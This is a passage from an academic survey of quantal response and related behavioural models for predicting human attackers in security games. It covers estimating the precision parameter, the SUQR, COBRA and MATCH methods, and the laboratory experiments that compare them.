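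Quantal response also has trouble predicting the effect of larger stakes. Quadrupling all payoffs is equivalent to quadrupling λ, so it should bring play closer to Nash, but McKelvey and colleagues found little support for this when they tested it. The matchers' share of heads fell from 64% to 59%, and the evaders' share rose from 23% to 26%, further from its Nash value. A version of the model in which people differ in precision fitted the data significantly better. Goeree and colleagues think risk aversion hides part of the effect of raising the stakes.

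Noise can push average choices past the middle of the available range. The primer by Goeree and colleagues describes an experiment in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sold one unit, while the higher-priced seller had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. Prices averaged about 68 when the fraction was 0.2, but 121 when it was 0.8. Undercutting gains little in the second case, so sellers make small upward errors, others expect those errors and raise their own prices, and the effect compounds. QRE gave averages of 78 and 128, using a precision the experimenters had already estimated from a different game. This is a stricter test than fitting λ to the prices themselves, and it suggests that precision sometimes carries over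 between games.

### Can QRE fit anything?

By the early 2000s QRE had matched data from auctions, bargaining and many other experiments. Haile and colleagues asked how strongly those matches supported the theory. They proved that if a modeller can choose the distribution of the errors freely, QRE can exactly fit any pattern of behaviour in any single game, provided every action is sometimes chosen. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, as long as their distributions can differ. It also remains true if the distributions must be identical, as long as the errors can be correlated.

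*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* uses an example to show how errors can be chosen to fit the behaviour. Option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2. The player always judges option 2 correctly. The error on option 1 is +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten, which averages zero. Nine times in ten, option 1 therefore appears to pay 3, and the player takes it. The model fits a player who chooses the worse option 90% of the time, but with different errors it would fit 40% or 99% equally well.

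Haile and colleagues also conclude that if any behaviour is compatible with any payoffs, a modeller cannot infer unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game. This is rarely a problem for experimenters, who set the payoffs, but a coast guard has to guess what a terrorist or smuggler values. If it also leaves the errors unrestricted, it cannot tell from a record of attacks under one patrol plan whether attackers avoid a target because they see little value in it or because they misjudge it.

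Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied by restricting how players may respond. In what they call a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising an action's expected payoff raises its probability, and of any two actions, the one with the higher expected payoff is always more likely. This last condition rules out the rigged example, and it holds whenever errors are independent and identically distributed, as nearly all applications assume.

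These conditions rule out many patterns of play even without a specific formula such as logit. Suppose the matcher in the game above played tails more than half the time. The evader would then gain more from heads and play it more than half the time. But heads would then be far better for the matcher, who would have to play it more often than tails, which contradicts the assumption. The matcher must therefore play heads at least half the time, and the evader must play heads between 10% and 50% of the time. Only a fifth of all possible pairs of frequencies meet both requirements. In the slightly different game that Goeree and colleagues analysed, the figure is a sixth.

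The restriction is tighter for an attacker who sees the coverage and has several targets. There are 24 ways to rank four targets by how often they are attacked, and only one matches their ranking by expected payoff. A defender who knows those payoffs can check the ranking without estimating λ.

Goeree and colleagues designed a test of this kind, using a game in which each player had a safe option, worth 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, worth 10 or 370. If players care only about expected money, every QRE with independent, identically distributed errors predicts that the column player will choose the risky option at least half the time. The 68 participants played in six groups, and column players chose the risky option less than half the time in every group and 35% of the time overall. Goeree and colleagues again turned to risk aversion, which accounts for the result. QRE's predictions can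 therefore fail, but the cause may be the assumed payoffs rather than the choice rule, and the data from one game may not show which.

Both sides agree that QRE makes testable predictions only when the errors are restricted, but they disagree about how reasonable the usual restrictions are. The primer calls the critique irrelevant because independent and identical errors are standard throughout applied economics. Haile and colleagues object that larger payoffs may come with larger errors and that people may misjudge similar options in similar ways. This worry is reasonable in security, where attackers know some targets much better than others. An attacker with only a vague idea of a remote pier will sometimes greatly overrate it, and may strike it more often than a better target that he can judge accurately. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that unequal errors could make people choose a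 worse option more often than a better one, but knew of no systematic evidence that this happens.

Even with independent and identical errors, a good fit can be weak evidence for the model. In one game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, the logit QRE assigns almost no probability to one action over a wide range of λ. The model can then match nearly any split between the other two, provided the Nash action is played at least as often as the alternative. Haile and colleagues recommend working out which outcomes a model allows in a given game before counting a good fit in its favor.

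Haile and colleagues see more promise in comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the errors keep the same distribution. Under that assumption, an action must become more common if its expected payoff rises and the payoffs of the others stay the same. If one action is removed and the payoffs of the rest stay the same, none of the rest may become less common. A defender can run both tests by changing the coverage. For example, the defender could guard one target so heavily that nobody can attack it, then check whether attacks on the others fall. Many published studies avoid such tests by estimating a new λ for every treatment. Haile and colleagues cite work in which a fixed error distribution predicted poorly across games, and other work in which the best-fitting distribution shifted as players gained experience.

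Goeree, Holt and colleagues later proposed a nonparametric generalisation of QRE in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*. It predicts a set of outcomes instead of a single point, partly to answer the doubts about whether QRE is falsifiable.

### Combining noise with limited reasoning

QRE players make errors in their choices but hold correct beliefs, while level-k players best-respond to beliefs that are wrong. People seem to have both noisy choices and wrong beliefs, so some models combine the two. In quantal level-k, which goes back to Stahl and Wilson's 1994 work, each level above 0 responds quantally to the level just below instead of best-responding. Quantal cognitive hierarchy makes the same change to the cognitive hierarchy model.

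The table shows how often attackers strike A in the two-target game when they cannot see the guard, level-0 players choose at random and everyone else has a precision of 0.35. Both hierarchy models use τ = 1.5.

| Model | Level-1 attacker | Level-2 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 100% | 0% |
| Quantal level-k | 74% | 47% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 74% | 58% |

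With noise, the level-2 attacker is close to indifferent, because a noisy level-1 defender leaves A unguarded about a quarter of the time. This assumes the attacker knows that defenders make errors. An attacker who expected the level-1 defender to make no errors would strike A only 20% of the time, so a modeller has to decide what each level believes about the others' precision as well as their reasoning. In the QRE at the same precision, every attacker strikes A 49% of the time.

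These hybrids have predicted human behaviour well. An and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison by James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown as showing that quantal level-k best predicts how people play games where both sides move at once. Models with errors also beat plain level-k in the experiments with rearranged boxes. Neither result concerns attackers who have watched a defence before choosing.

The hybrids also have the weaknesses of both kinds of model. A modeller must add at least one precision parameter to the assumptions that a level model already needs, and different combinations of these can produce similar choices. If half of all strikes fall on A, the attackers may be choosing at random, or they may be a mixture of level-1 and level-2 reasoners with moderate precision. If the attackers could see the guard, only those choosing at random would still strike A half the time.

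### Which family suits which attacker

An and colleagues used quantal response in their patrol planner for the Port of Boston, although they knew that quantal level-k had the better record in simultaneous games. They considered level-k reasoning "not applicable" because the attacker in a Stackelberg security game observes the defender's strategy. He does not need to predict that strategy, so he can err only in how he responds to the coverage.

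This reasoning is sound if the attacker knows the coverage and trusts it. It fails if the plan is secret, or if surveillance is too costly or risky. An attacker who has watched for only a few days must combine a handful of sightings with a prior idea of how defenders behave, which level-k reasoning may supply. An attacker must also guess if he suspects that the patrols he saw were staged, or expects the defender to change the plan before he strikes. Attackers who would get in each other's way must guess what the others will do, even if they all know the coverage.

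The choice of model affects the defence. A level-1 attacker with a precision of 0.35 who cannot see the coverage strikes A 74% of the time. Against this attacker, a defender who always guards A loses only 1.04 per attack, compared with 2.31 under the 0.8 plan, which is best if the same attacker can see the coverage. But if the defender always guards A and the plan leaks, the loss rises to 3.21, which is worse than under the minimax defence. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore needs the plan to stay secret as well as the model to be right.

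A quantal level model is the natural choice if the plan is hidden and the situation is new to the attacker. QRE becomes more plausible if both sides have faced each other many times and their behaviour has settled, because experience can correct beliefs. Goeree and colleagues similarly assign models of introspection to first encounters, learning models to the adjustment period and equilibrium to stable patterns.

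An attacker who knows the coverage may still weigh it incorrectly. He might focus on the largest reward and give too little weight to coverage, an error the logit rule can represent only as general imprecision. Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) keeps the noisy choice but replaces expected payoff with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty, with the weights fitted to data.

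## Fitting the model and computing a defence from it

A defender using quantal response needs a value for λ, and usually has to estimate it from past attacks. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes those attacks most probable.

### Estimating λ from attacks

Suppose the guard in the two-target game has spent 77.5% of the time at A (x = 0.775). An attacker who knows this expects 2.25 from striking A and 3.10 from striking B, a difference of 0.85. Under the logit rule, the probability of a strike on A is

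p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.85 × λ)).

If 40 of 100 independent attackers hit A, the likelihood is proportional to p^40 × (1 − p)^60, which is largest when p equals the observed share, 0.4. That requires exp(0.85 × λ) = 1.5, so λ = 0.405/0.85, or about 0.48.

A few attacks change the estimate a lot. It would be 0.24 if 45 attackers had hit A, and 0.73 if 35 had. A 95% confidence interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.01 to 0.95.

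The estimate is this imprecise because x = 0.775 makes the two targets almost equally attractive, so even a precise attacker has little reason to prefer one. If the guard had always stood at A, 100 attacks would have given a standard error of about 0.07 instead of 0.24. But at λ = 0.48, the defender would lose about 3.5 per attack under that plan instead of 2.76. An analyst can spot the problem by refitting the model without a handful of the attacks and checking whether the estimate of λ changes sharply.

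Another common mistake is to reuse λ after changing the payoff scale. If the defender used units a tenth the size, the same payoffs would be 22.5 and 31, and the same 40 attacks would give λ = 0.048. Someone who kept the old value of 0.48 would predict that only 2% of attackers hit A. A typical symptom of this mistake is predictions much more lopsided than the actual attacks.

The estimate can also fall at its lower limit, 0. If 60 of the 100 attackers had hit A, the less rewarding target, the best fit would be λ = 0, because any positive λ implies fewer attacks on A than on the more rewarding target. When λ comes out at 0 although attacks clearly favour one target, the defender has probably misjudged the payoffs or chosen the wrong rule.

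Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, found that λ can be unstable in practice. They re-estimated it separately for 15 payoff tables in a game with eight targets and three guards, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. They concluded that a defender probably can't pool data from different settings. Even with λ fitted to each table, the model's predictions differed significantly from people's choices in all 15 cases. The researchers had drawn these tables from games in which a quantal response plan had already done badly, so the sample was not random.

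The same exercise shows that an error in λ matters more in some games than in others. In one payoff table, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.48 changed the coverages by a total of 0.07 across the eight targets. In another, lowering it to 0.43 changed them by 0.40. A defender can check how sensitive its plan is to λ by recomputing the plan for several values, which requires no further data.

### Fitting separate weights with SUQR

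Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed SUQR because people may use a simple rule of thumb instead of working out expected payoffs. An attacker's subjective value for a target is

V = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

and V replaces λ × expected payoff in the logit rule. The model needs no separate λ, because doubling λ would have the same effect as doubling all three weights.

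Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten more percentage points of coverage reduce a target's odds of attack by about 63%, regardless of its reward and penalty. In plain quantal response, the effect depends on both. The same ten points lower the attacker's expected payoff by 2 if the reward is 10 and the penalty −10, but by only 0.4 if they are 2 and −2.

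If N attackers face the same plan and N_t of them choose target t, the log-likelihood of the weights is

log L = Σ N_t × V_t − N × log Σ exp(V_t),

where both sums run over the targets. The first term is linear in the weights. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials curves upwards, so subtracting it makes the whole expression concave, like a hill with no separate lower peaks. A solver that keeps climbing will reach the maximum from any starting point.

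Many sets of weights can still maximize the likelihood. This happens in the two-target game if all the data come from x = 0.775. Both penalties are 0, so w₃ has no effect. Weights of −10 on coverage and 0.85 on reward predict that 40% of attackers hit A, and so do weights of −2 and 0.12. If the guard then raises the coverage of A to 0.9, the first pair predicts 5% and the second 29%. If a solver started from different points returns different weights with the same likelihood, the defender needs data from another coverage plan.

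Adding more weights doesn't necessarily improve the model. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version with five, which added the defender's reward and penalty. They checked each model on 100 other payoff tables. The three-weight version passed a test of fit in 51% of them, the five-weight version in 44% and plain quantal response in 8%. A model that does better on the data used to fit it but worse on new data has probably fitted noise. The comparison with plain quantal response somewhat favours SUQR, because the SUQR weights came from the same experiment as the test games, while λ came from an earlier one.

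### The best plan against a quantal attacker

Once the defender has a λ, the loss from any plan in the two-target game is

p × 10(1 − x) + (1 − p) × 4x,

where p, the share of attacks on A, itself depends on x. Raising x makes attacks on A less costly but moves some attackers to B. At λ = 0.5 the two effects balance at an x of about 0.775. About 40% of attacks then fall on A, and the defender loses 2.76 on average, compared with 2.86 under the minimax defence.

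A best responder would always hit B under this plan, and the defender would lose 3.10. The plan gains the defender about 0.09 if the attacker is quantal and loses it about an extra 0.24 if the attacker is a best responder. If these are the only two possible types, the defender should use the plan only when it is at least 72% sure the attacker is quantal.

The table shows the loss from four plans. Each of the last three is close to the best plan for one of the estimates of λ above.

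| Coverage of A | λ = 0.24 | λ = 0.48 | λ = 0.73 | Best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (minimax) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.76 | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| 0.775 | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| 0.85 | 2.66 | 2.85 | 3.02 | 3.40 |

Underestimating λ does more harm than overestimating it. A defender who sets x = 0.85 because it believes λ is 0.24 does worse than minimax if λ is really 0.73. A defender who makes the opposite error, setting x = 0.76 when λ is 0.24, still beats minimax but loses some of the possible gain. The defender can check whether its plan still beats minimax without re-estimating λ, by tracking the share of attacks that fall on A. Any plan that covers A more than minimax does is better than minimax only while that share exceeds two in seven. At x = 0.775, this holds for any λ below about 1.08.

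The shape of the response matters even more than λ. Suppose 80% of attackers choose at random and 20% are best responders. At x = 0.775 they also hit A 40% of the time, so a defender who saw 100 attacks under that plan could not distinguish them from logit attackers with λ = 0.48. But the best plan against this mixture is to guard A all the time, which loses 2.4 against the mixture and about 3.5 against the logit attackers. A defender could tell the two populations apart by moving to x = 0.9, where the mixture would still hit A 40% of the time and the logit attackers only 22%.

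Often there are few attacks to learn from. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe, in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, point out that behavioural models need a lot of data, which domains such as wildlife protection may lack. To choose λ for Boston, An and colleagues started instead from a range of values that seemed plausible to Coast Guard experts. They computed a plan for each of several values, tested each plan against attackers from the whole range, and kept the one with the best average result. This method protects against a wrong λ but not against a wrong choice rule. Applied to the three values of λ in the table, it would narrowly favour x = 0.775 over 0.76.

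### Finding the plan when there are many targets

With two targets a computer can simply try every value of x in small steps. With eight targets and steps of one percentage point there are already billions of combinations. The general problem is to choose the coverage of every target so as to maximise

Σ a_t × D_t / Σ a_t,

where D_t is the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target t, and a_t is exp(λ × the attacker's expected payoff there). The total coverage cannot exceed the number of guards, and no single coverage can exceed 1.

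This problem is non-convex, so a plan that no small change can improve may still not be the best plan overall. Moving guards to one target changes the probability of attack on all the others, and the objective can have several peaks of different heights. A solver that only makes small improvements to its current plan may stop at one of the lower peaks.

The first algorithm for this problem, BRQR (best response to quantal response), runs a hill-climbing search from many random starting points and keeps the best result. Yang (2013) used 300 starts. More starts make it more likely that one reaches the highest peak, but don't guarantee it. If different starts end at plans with different payoffs, some of them have missed the highest peak. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, found that BRQR's plans got worse quickly as the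 number of targets grew, and that going from 20 to 100 starts helped very little.

They proposed PASAQ (piecewise linear approximation of optimal strategy against quantal response), which finds the best plan by repeatedly asking whether any plan earns at least some amount r. The denominator above is always positive, so a plan earns at least r exactly when

Σ a_t × (r − D_t) ≤ 0.

This removes the fraction and leaves a sum in which each term depends on the coverage of only one target. PASAQ looks for the plan that minimises the sum. If the minimum is zero or less, r is achievable and the algorithm tries a higher value. Otherwise it tries a lower one, and each test halves the remaining range.

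In the two-target game with λ = 0.5, we can search over losses instead. The loss cannot be below 0, and splitting the guard's time equally gives a loss of 4.45, so the smallest possible loss lies in that range. No plan gets the loss down to the midpoint, 2.23, but some plan gets it down to 3.34, the midpoint of the remaining range. After seven checks, we know the smallest possible loss is between 2.75 and 2.78.

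Each question is still a non-convex problem, because every term in the sum contains an exponential curve. PASAQ replaces each curve with K straight segments and adds variables that can only be 0 or 1, so that coverage fills the segments in order. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers can find the overall optimum.

Yang and colleagues proved that PASAQ's plan comes as close to the best one as the user wants, given enough segments and a small enough final range. The constants in this guarantee grow exponentially with λ times the spread of the attacker's payoffs, so the bound can be very loose for precise attackers. In their tests, with λ = 0.76, using more than ten segments gave almost the same payoff as an exact method. A user can check whether there are enough segments by computing the payoff of PASAQ's plan with the original formula. If it differs noticeably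 from the payoff the solver returns, K should be larger.

The exact method, GOSAQ, replaces each coverage with an exponential of it, which makes every question convex. It is the better choice when any guard can protect any target. Many real schedules are more restricted. For example, an air marshal who flies from city A to city B cannot then board a flight from C to D. Under such constraints GOSAQ loses its guarantee and becomes very slow, while PASAQ solved problems with 200 targets and 12,000 possible assignments in under four minutes. A plan that ignores the constraints can call for coverages that no roster can produce.

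### Hedges that need less modelling

A defender that distrusts its estimate of λ can use a method that relies less on assumptions about how the attacker makes mistakes. The best known are COBRA, MATCH and monotonic maximin. In a zero-sum game like the two-target example, all three give the minimax defence (COBRA does so if the attacker sees the coverage correctly). The defender doesn't need to guard against the attacker's mistakes in such a game, because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and so any mistake by the attacker helps the defender.

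They differ when the payoffs don't mirror each other. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Monotonic Maximin*, give an example with three targets and one guard:

| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if guarded | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Defender, if unguarded | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Attacker, if guarded | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Attacker, if unguarded | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The next table gives the defender's expected payoff from five plans for this game. The third column assumes a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. The fourth column gives the lowest payoff if the attacker hits better targets at least as often as worse ones. The last column gives the lowest payoff whatever the attacker does.

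| Plan | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Perfect attacker | Worst attacker who favours better targets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0.15, 0.64, 0.21 | 3.5 | −3.8 | −7.5 |
| COBRA (ε = 1) | 0.18, 0.59, 0.23 | 2.6 | −3.9 | −7.2 |
| MATCH (β = 1) | 0.26, 0.40, 0.34 | −0.8 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Monotonic maximin | 0.37, 0.53, 0.10 | 1.5 | −3.7 | −8.8 |
| Minimax | 0.33, 0.20, 0.47 | −4.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 |

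The Stackelberg plan makes all three targets equally attractive to the attacker and relies on him to choose target 2. If he chooses either of the others, the defender's payoff drops from 3.5 to about −7.5.

**COBRA** removes this reliance on ties. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) assume that the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and maximise the defender's worst-case payoff over those choices. With ε = 0, the method gives the Stackelberg plan. Once ε is more than twice the attacker's largest payoff in absolute value, the attacker may choose any target, and the method gives the minimax defence.

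COBRA's protection stops abruptly at the tolerance. With ε = 1, COBRA moves just enough coverage to make targets 1 and 3 exactly 1 point worse for the attacker, which takes them out of consideration. If the attacker makes a slightly larger mistake, the defender still loses about 10 points. Users can find this weakness by computing the defender's payoff at the targets just outside the tolerance.

COBRA also has a second parameter, α, for attackers who have watched too little to know the plan, and assumes that they mix what they saw with a belief that the guard is equally likely to take any action. In the two-target game, an attacker with α = 0.3 would perceive a coverage of 0.806 at A as 0.714 and find the two targets equally attractive. The defender loses 1.94 if he then picks A, but 3.22 if he has no such bias and attacks B. Unlike ε, α relies on the attacker making a particular error, and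 setting it too high makes the defender's plan riskier.

**MATCH** replaces the hard edge with a gradual limit. For every target the attacker might choose by mistake, it requires that

defender's loss from the mistake ≤ β × attacker's loss from the mistake.

Each loss is relative to what that side would get if the attacker chose his best target. The method then maximises the defender's payoff against a perfect attacker. A very large β makes the limit irrelevant (except for ties) and gives the Stackelberg plan. With β = 0, the defender must not lose anything when the attacker makes a mistake, which gives the same worst-case guarantee as the minimax defence. In the example with β = 1, if the attacker hits target 1 instead of target 2, he and the defender each lose 4.8.

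Pita and colleagues, who proposed MATCH in the study with the 15 values of λ, kept β at 1 throughout and left finding a better value to later work. Nguyen and colleagues suggested trying 100 values of β between 0 and 5 and keeping the one that does best against a SUQR attacker. That may improve the plan, but it brings back the model that MATCH was meant to avoid. The right β also depends on the units of the attacker's payoffs. Doubling all his payoffs doesn't change his preferences, but it doubles his measured loss from each mistake, so β = 1 allows the defender to lose twice as much. Rescaling the attacker's payoffs therefore requires adjusting β to keep the plan the same. The same is true of COBRA's ε.

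**Monotonic maximin** has no parameters. It assumes only that the attacker never attacks a target that is worse for him more often than a better one, and attacks equally good targets equally often. Every regular quantal response model meets this condition, whatever its λ. The defender chooses the plan that gives her the best worst-case result against such attackers. Jiang and colleagues showed that for any plan, the worst case is an attacker who spreads his attacks evenly over his best few targets. The defender can therefore evaluate a plan by computing her result when he attacks only his best target, then his best two, and so on, and taking the lowest.

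One objection is that this is too cautious, because regular quantal response also satisfies other conditions. Jiang and colleagues answered that for any given plan, some regular quantal attacker comes arbitrarily close to the worst case. But that attacker may differ from plan to plan, whereas a real attacker has one way of responding. The method is also slow, because the plan determines which targets are better and the number of possible rankings grows very quickly. A faster version assumes only that the attacker hits his best target at least as often as any other.

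In the example, monotonic maximin guarantees −3.7, the best in its column, but it does so by making targets 2 and 3 exactly equal for the attacker. If the defender has slightly underestimated how much the attacker values target 3, a perfect attacker will always hit it, and the defender's payoff will be −8.8. A defender can detect this weakness by changing the payoffs slightly and recomputing the attacker's reply to the same plan.

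An attacker who doesn't rank targets by expected payoff can also break the guarantee. Under the monotonic maximin plan, target 3 has low coverage, so a SUQR attacker with the weights that Nguyen and colleagues fitted would attack it 73% of the time. The defender would get about −6.2. Those weights come from games with eight targets and may not apply to this one, but SUQR does describe attackers who put too much weight on coverage. In laboratory games, MATCH often beat plans based on plain quantal response, and plans based on SUQR later beat MATCH.

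## Testing the models against human attackers

Most of the human tests of these models use an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure". Its eight gates represent the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, and three guards protect them. The player, as the attacker, sees each gate's coverage (the probability that it is guarded) and what each side would gain or lose there, but not where the guards currently are. The player then opens one gate and wins or loses points, which convert into money. In an example from *Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, 2014), a gate with coverage 0.59 gives the player 8 points if unguarded and −3 if guarded, so opening it earns about 1.5 points on average.

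Researchers compute a plan from each model, show the plans to the same or similar players, and compare the defender's average expected payoff from the gates the players open. Because the score uses expected payoffs, it doesn't depend on where the guards happened to be. Players know the exact coverage, so the game tests how they respond to it but not how well they could learn it by watching.

### Quantal response against perfect rationality

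*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) tested a quantal response plan against several rival plans. An and colleagues report the results for 40 players and seven payoff tables. Players started with $8, won or lost 10 cents per point and finished with about $14 on average.

In all seven tables, the defender did better on average with the quantal plan than with the Stackelberg plan, which assumes a perfect attacker. The difference was statistically significant in five. The quantal plan also beat COBRA in all seven, but the difference was significant in only three. The other two plans used prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people weigh losses more than gains and overrate small probabilities. The basic version did significantly worse than the quantal plan in every table. A version that allowed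 for small errors did worse in three tables and about as well in the other four.

Yang describes a larger experiment on the same seven tables, with at least 80 online workers playing each game. About two-thirds of their choices were not the best response. On average, the quantal plans significantly beat the Stackelberg plan in six tables and the minimax defence in all seven, so caution alone doesn't explain their success. But the minimax defence usually had the best result against the single most damaging player, so a defender who could not survive one bad attack might still prefer it.

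The same experiment shows how a plan with a sharp tolerance can fail. In one payoff table, an attacker who opened a certain gate gained 1 point if it was unguarded and lost 10 if it was guarded. COBRA treated the gate as too unattractive for attackers to choose and guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they found it unguarded.

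Low coverage may have attracted these players even though the prize was poor. Yang tested this with a variant of quantal response that makes the least-covered gate more attractive. In two new tables where the defender stood to lose a lot at that gate, more than 10% of players opened it under the ordinary quantal plans. Plans based on the variant covered it more heavily, nobody opened it, and the defender did significantly better. In two other tables, where the gate mattered little to the defender, both kinds of plan did about equally well.

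### MATCH against quantal response

When Pita and colleagues introduced MATCH, they argued that results from only seven payoff tables can be misleading. They generated 1,000 tables and selected 100, ranging from ones where MATCH and the quantal plan were nearly identical to ones where they differed greatly. Between 25 and 42 people played each table. They excluded anyone who failed to pick an obviously best gate in two check games. Including follow-up tests, the study involved 363 people and 8,823 games.

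MATCH did significantly better than the quantal plan in 42 of the 100 tables and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. Even if the plans were equally good, a few of the 100 comparisons would be significant by chance, which could account for some of the 6 but not for the 42.

Pita and colleagues also tested whether people's choices were consistent with the quantal model's predictions.

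| | MATCH better | No significant difference | Quantal plan better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rejected the predictions | 40 | 40 | 3 | 83 |
| Test did not reject them | 2 | 12 | 3 | 17 |

With so few people spread over eight gates, the test can miss moderate errors, so its failure to reject the quantal model on 17 tables doesn't show that the model was accurate there. Pita and colleagues stress that the quantal plan won on only 3 of those 17 tables, and conclude that even a decent model may not be good enough. But MATCH won on only 2 of them, and nearly all its wins came on tables where the quantal model had clearly mispredicted people's choices.

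A poor choice of λ may have hurt the quantal plan. The researchers had used 0.75, close to an estimate from earlier work. To check this, they fitted λ separately to 15 of the tables MATCH had won and got the values from 0.01 to 1.39 mentioned earlier. Replacing 0.75 with the lowest value moved about half of the total guard time to different gates.

When 41 people played against the refitted plans, MATCH was still significantly better in 8 of the 15 tables, and neither plan was better in the other 7. The seven ties are weak evidence that refitting helped, because one-sided results tend to be less one-sided when an experiment is repeated.

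### Why λ changes from table to table

One possible reason is that players weren't comparing expected payoffs. Suppose an attacker follows SUQR with the weights Nguyen and colleagues fitted (−9.85, 0.37 and 0.15) and chooses between two gates, first in one payoff table and then in another. An analyst who assumes plain quantal response fits λ to the choices.

| | Gate 1: coverage, reward, penalty | Gate 2: coverage, reward, penalty | Difference in expected payoff | How often the attacker picks the better gate | Fitted λ |
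|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 0.3, 4, −4 | 0.5, 10, −4 | 1.4 in favour of gate 2 | 56% | 0.18 |
| Second table | 0.3, 4, −4 | 0.5, 4, −4 | 1.6 in favour of gate 1 | 88% | 1.23 |

The attacker chooses the same way in both tables. In the first, the attacker's dislike of coverage works against expected payoff, so the choices look almost random. In the second, it works in the same direction as expected payoff, so the choices look precise. If λ varies this much, the defender should check the assumed utility function before concluding that attackers are more careful in some places than in others.

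People may choose more precisely in some games than in others. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected over 90,000 choices in 2,416 games where two players each had two options. They scored models on a scale from 0% for random prediction to 100% for a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a model combining one step of reasoning, risk aversion and a single level of noise for all games scored 82%. A two-step version scored 96% when both the noise and players' beliefs about others' noise could vary between games. Choices were noisier in more complex games, where people also took longer and felt less sure of their answers.

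Players in those games had to guess what the other side would do, whereas an attacker in the eight-gate game can see the coverage. Still, the results suggest that λ depends on the problem as well as the person. Averaging over many tables can hide this variation. Yang got 0.55 from one large set of games and 0.76 from another. These values look similar, and plans based on them performed about equally well in the seven original tables. But the best fit for one table was 0.01, which the defender could not have predicted from either average.

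### SUQR against MATCH

After MATCH's success, it was unclear whether modelling attackers was worth the trouble. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by comparing MATCH with plans based on SUQR in a study with 547 people and 11,102 games. They used 22 payoff tables in each setting, and for the eight-gate games they chose tables where the competing plans differed.

| Players and game | Source of the SUQR weights | SUQR significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better | Tables where SUQR had the higher average |
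|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Online workers, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | Online workers, 8 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | Online workers, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 | 18 |

The first row reverses the earlier result. Further comparisons suggest that SUQR's utility function produced much of the improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same utility function, the new version significantly beat the original in 11 tables and lost in 3. The SUQR plan still beat this new version in 8 tables and lost in 2. When they also used SUQR to choose MATCH's parameter β, the two methods, both now reliant on SUQR, performed similarly. The SUQR plan won in 5 tables and lost in 3, with no significant difference in the other 14.

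SUQR predicted attackers' choices better than plain quantal response did, but it was still often wrong. According to Yang, a statistical test found people's choices consistent with SUQR in 20 of 44 games, and with plain quantal response in 7. A model can still improve the defence when its predicted attack frequencies are inaccurate, provided the errors don't lead defenders to guard the wrong places.

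Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, give the example of a defender with one guard and three targets. The targets are equally valuable to the defender but worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to a best-responding attacker. The best plan splits the guard's time equally between the first two. A defender who wrongly estimated the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would choose the same plan.

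Perrault and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model on data from human players. One optimised the accuracy of the predictions, and the other optimised the defender's payoff. The first had 2 to 20% lower prediction error but led to a lower payoff for the defender. Tests of opponent models should therefore compare the resulting defences as well as the predictions.

### Experts and larger games

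The online workers might have been unusually careless, so Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts played the same 22 eight-gate tables, against SUQR plans that used weights fitted to the online workers. These plans beat the Stackelberg plan in all 22 tables, and the difference was significant in 19. Even trained people did not respond to the coverage well enough to justify assuming a perfectly rational attacker.

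SUQR's advantage over MATCH mostly disappeared, with 6 significant wins to MATCH's 3. Significant differences are harder to find in a smaller group, but that can't fully explain the change, because SUQR's average was higher in only 11 of the 22 tables, down from 16.

Fitting plain quantal response to all the choices in these tables gave a λ of 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. The difference is small. If one of two gates is worth a point more than the other, a player with λ = 0.91 picks it 71% of the time and one with λ = 0.77 picks it 68% of the time. The experts earned more on average in 34 of 44 games, but significantly more in only 9. The workers earned significantly more in one.

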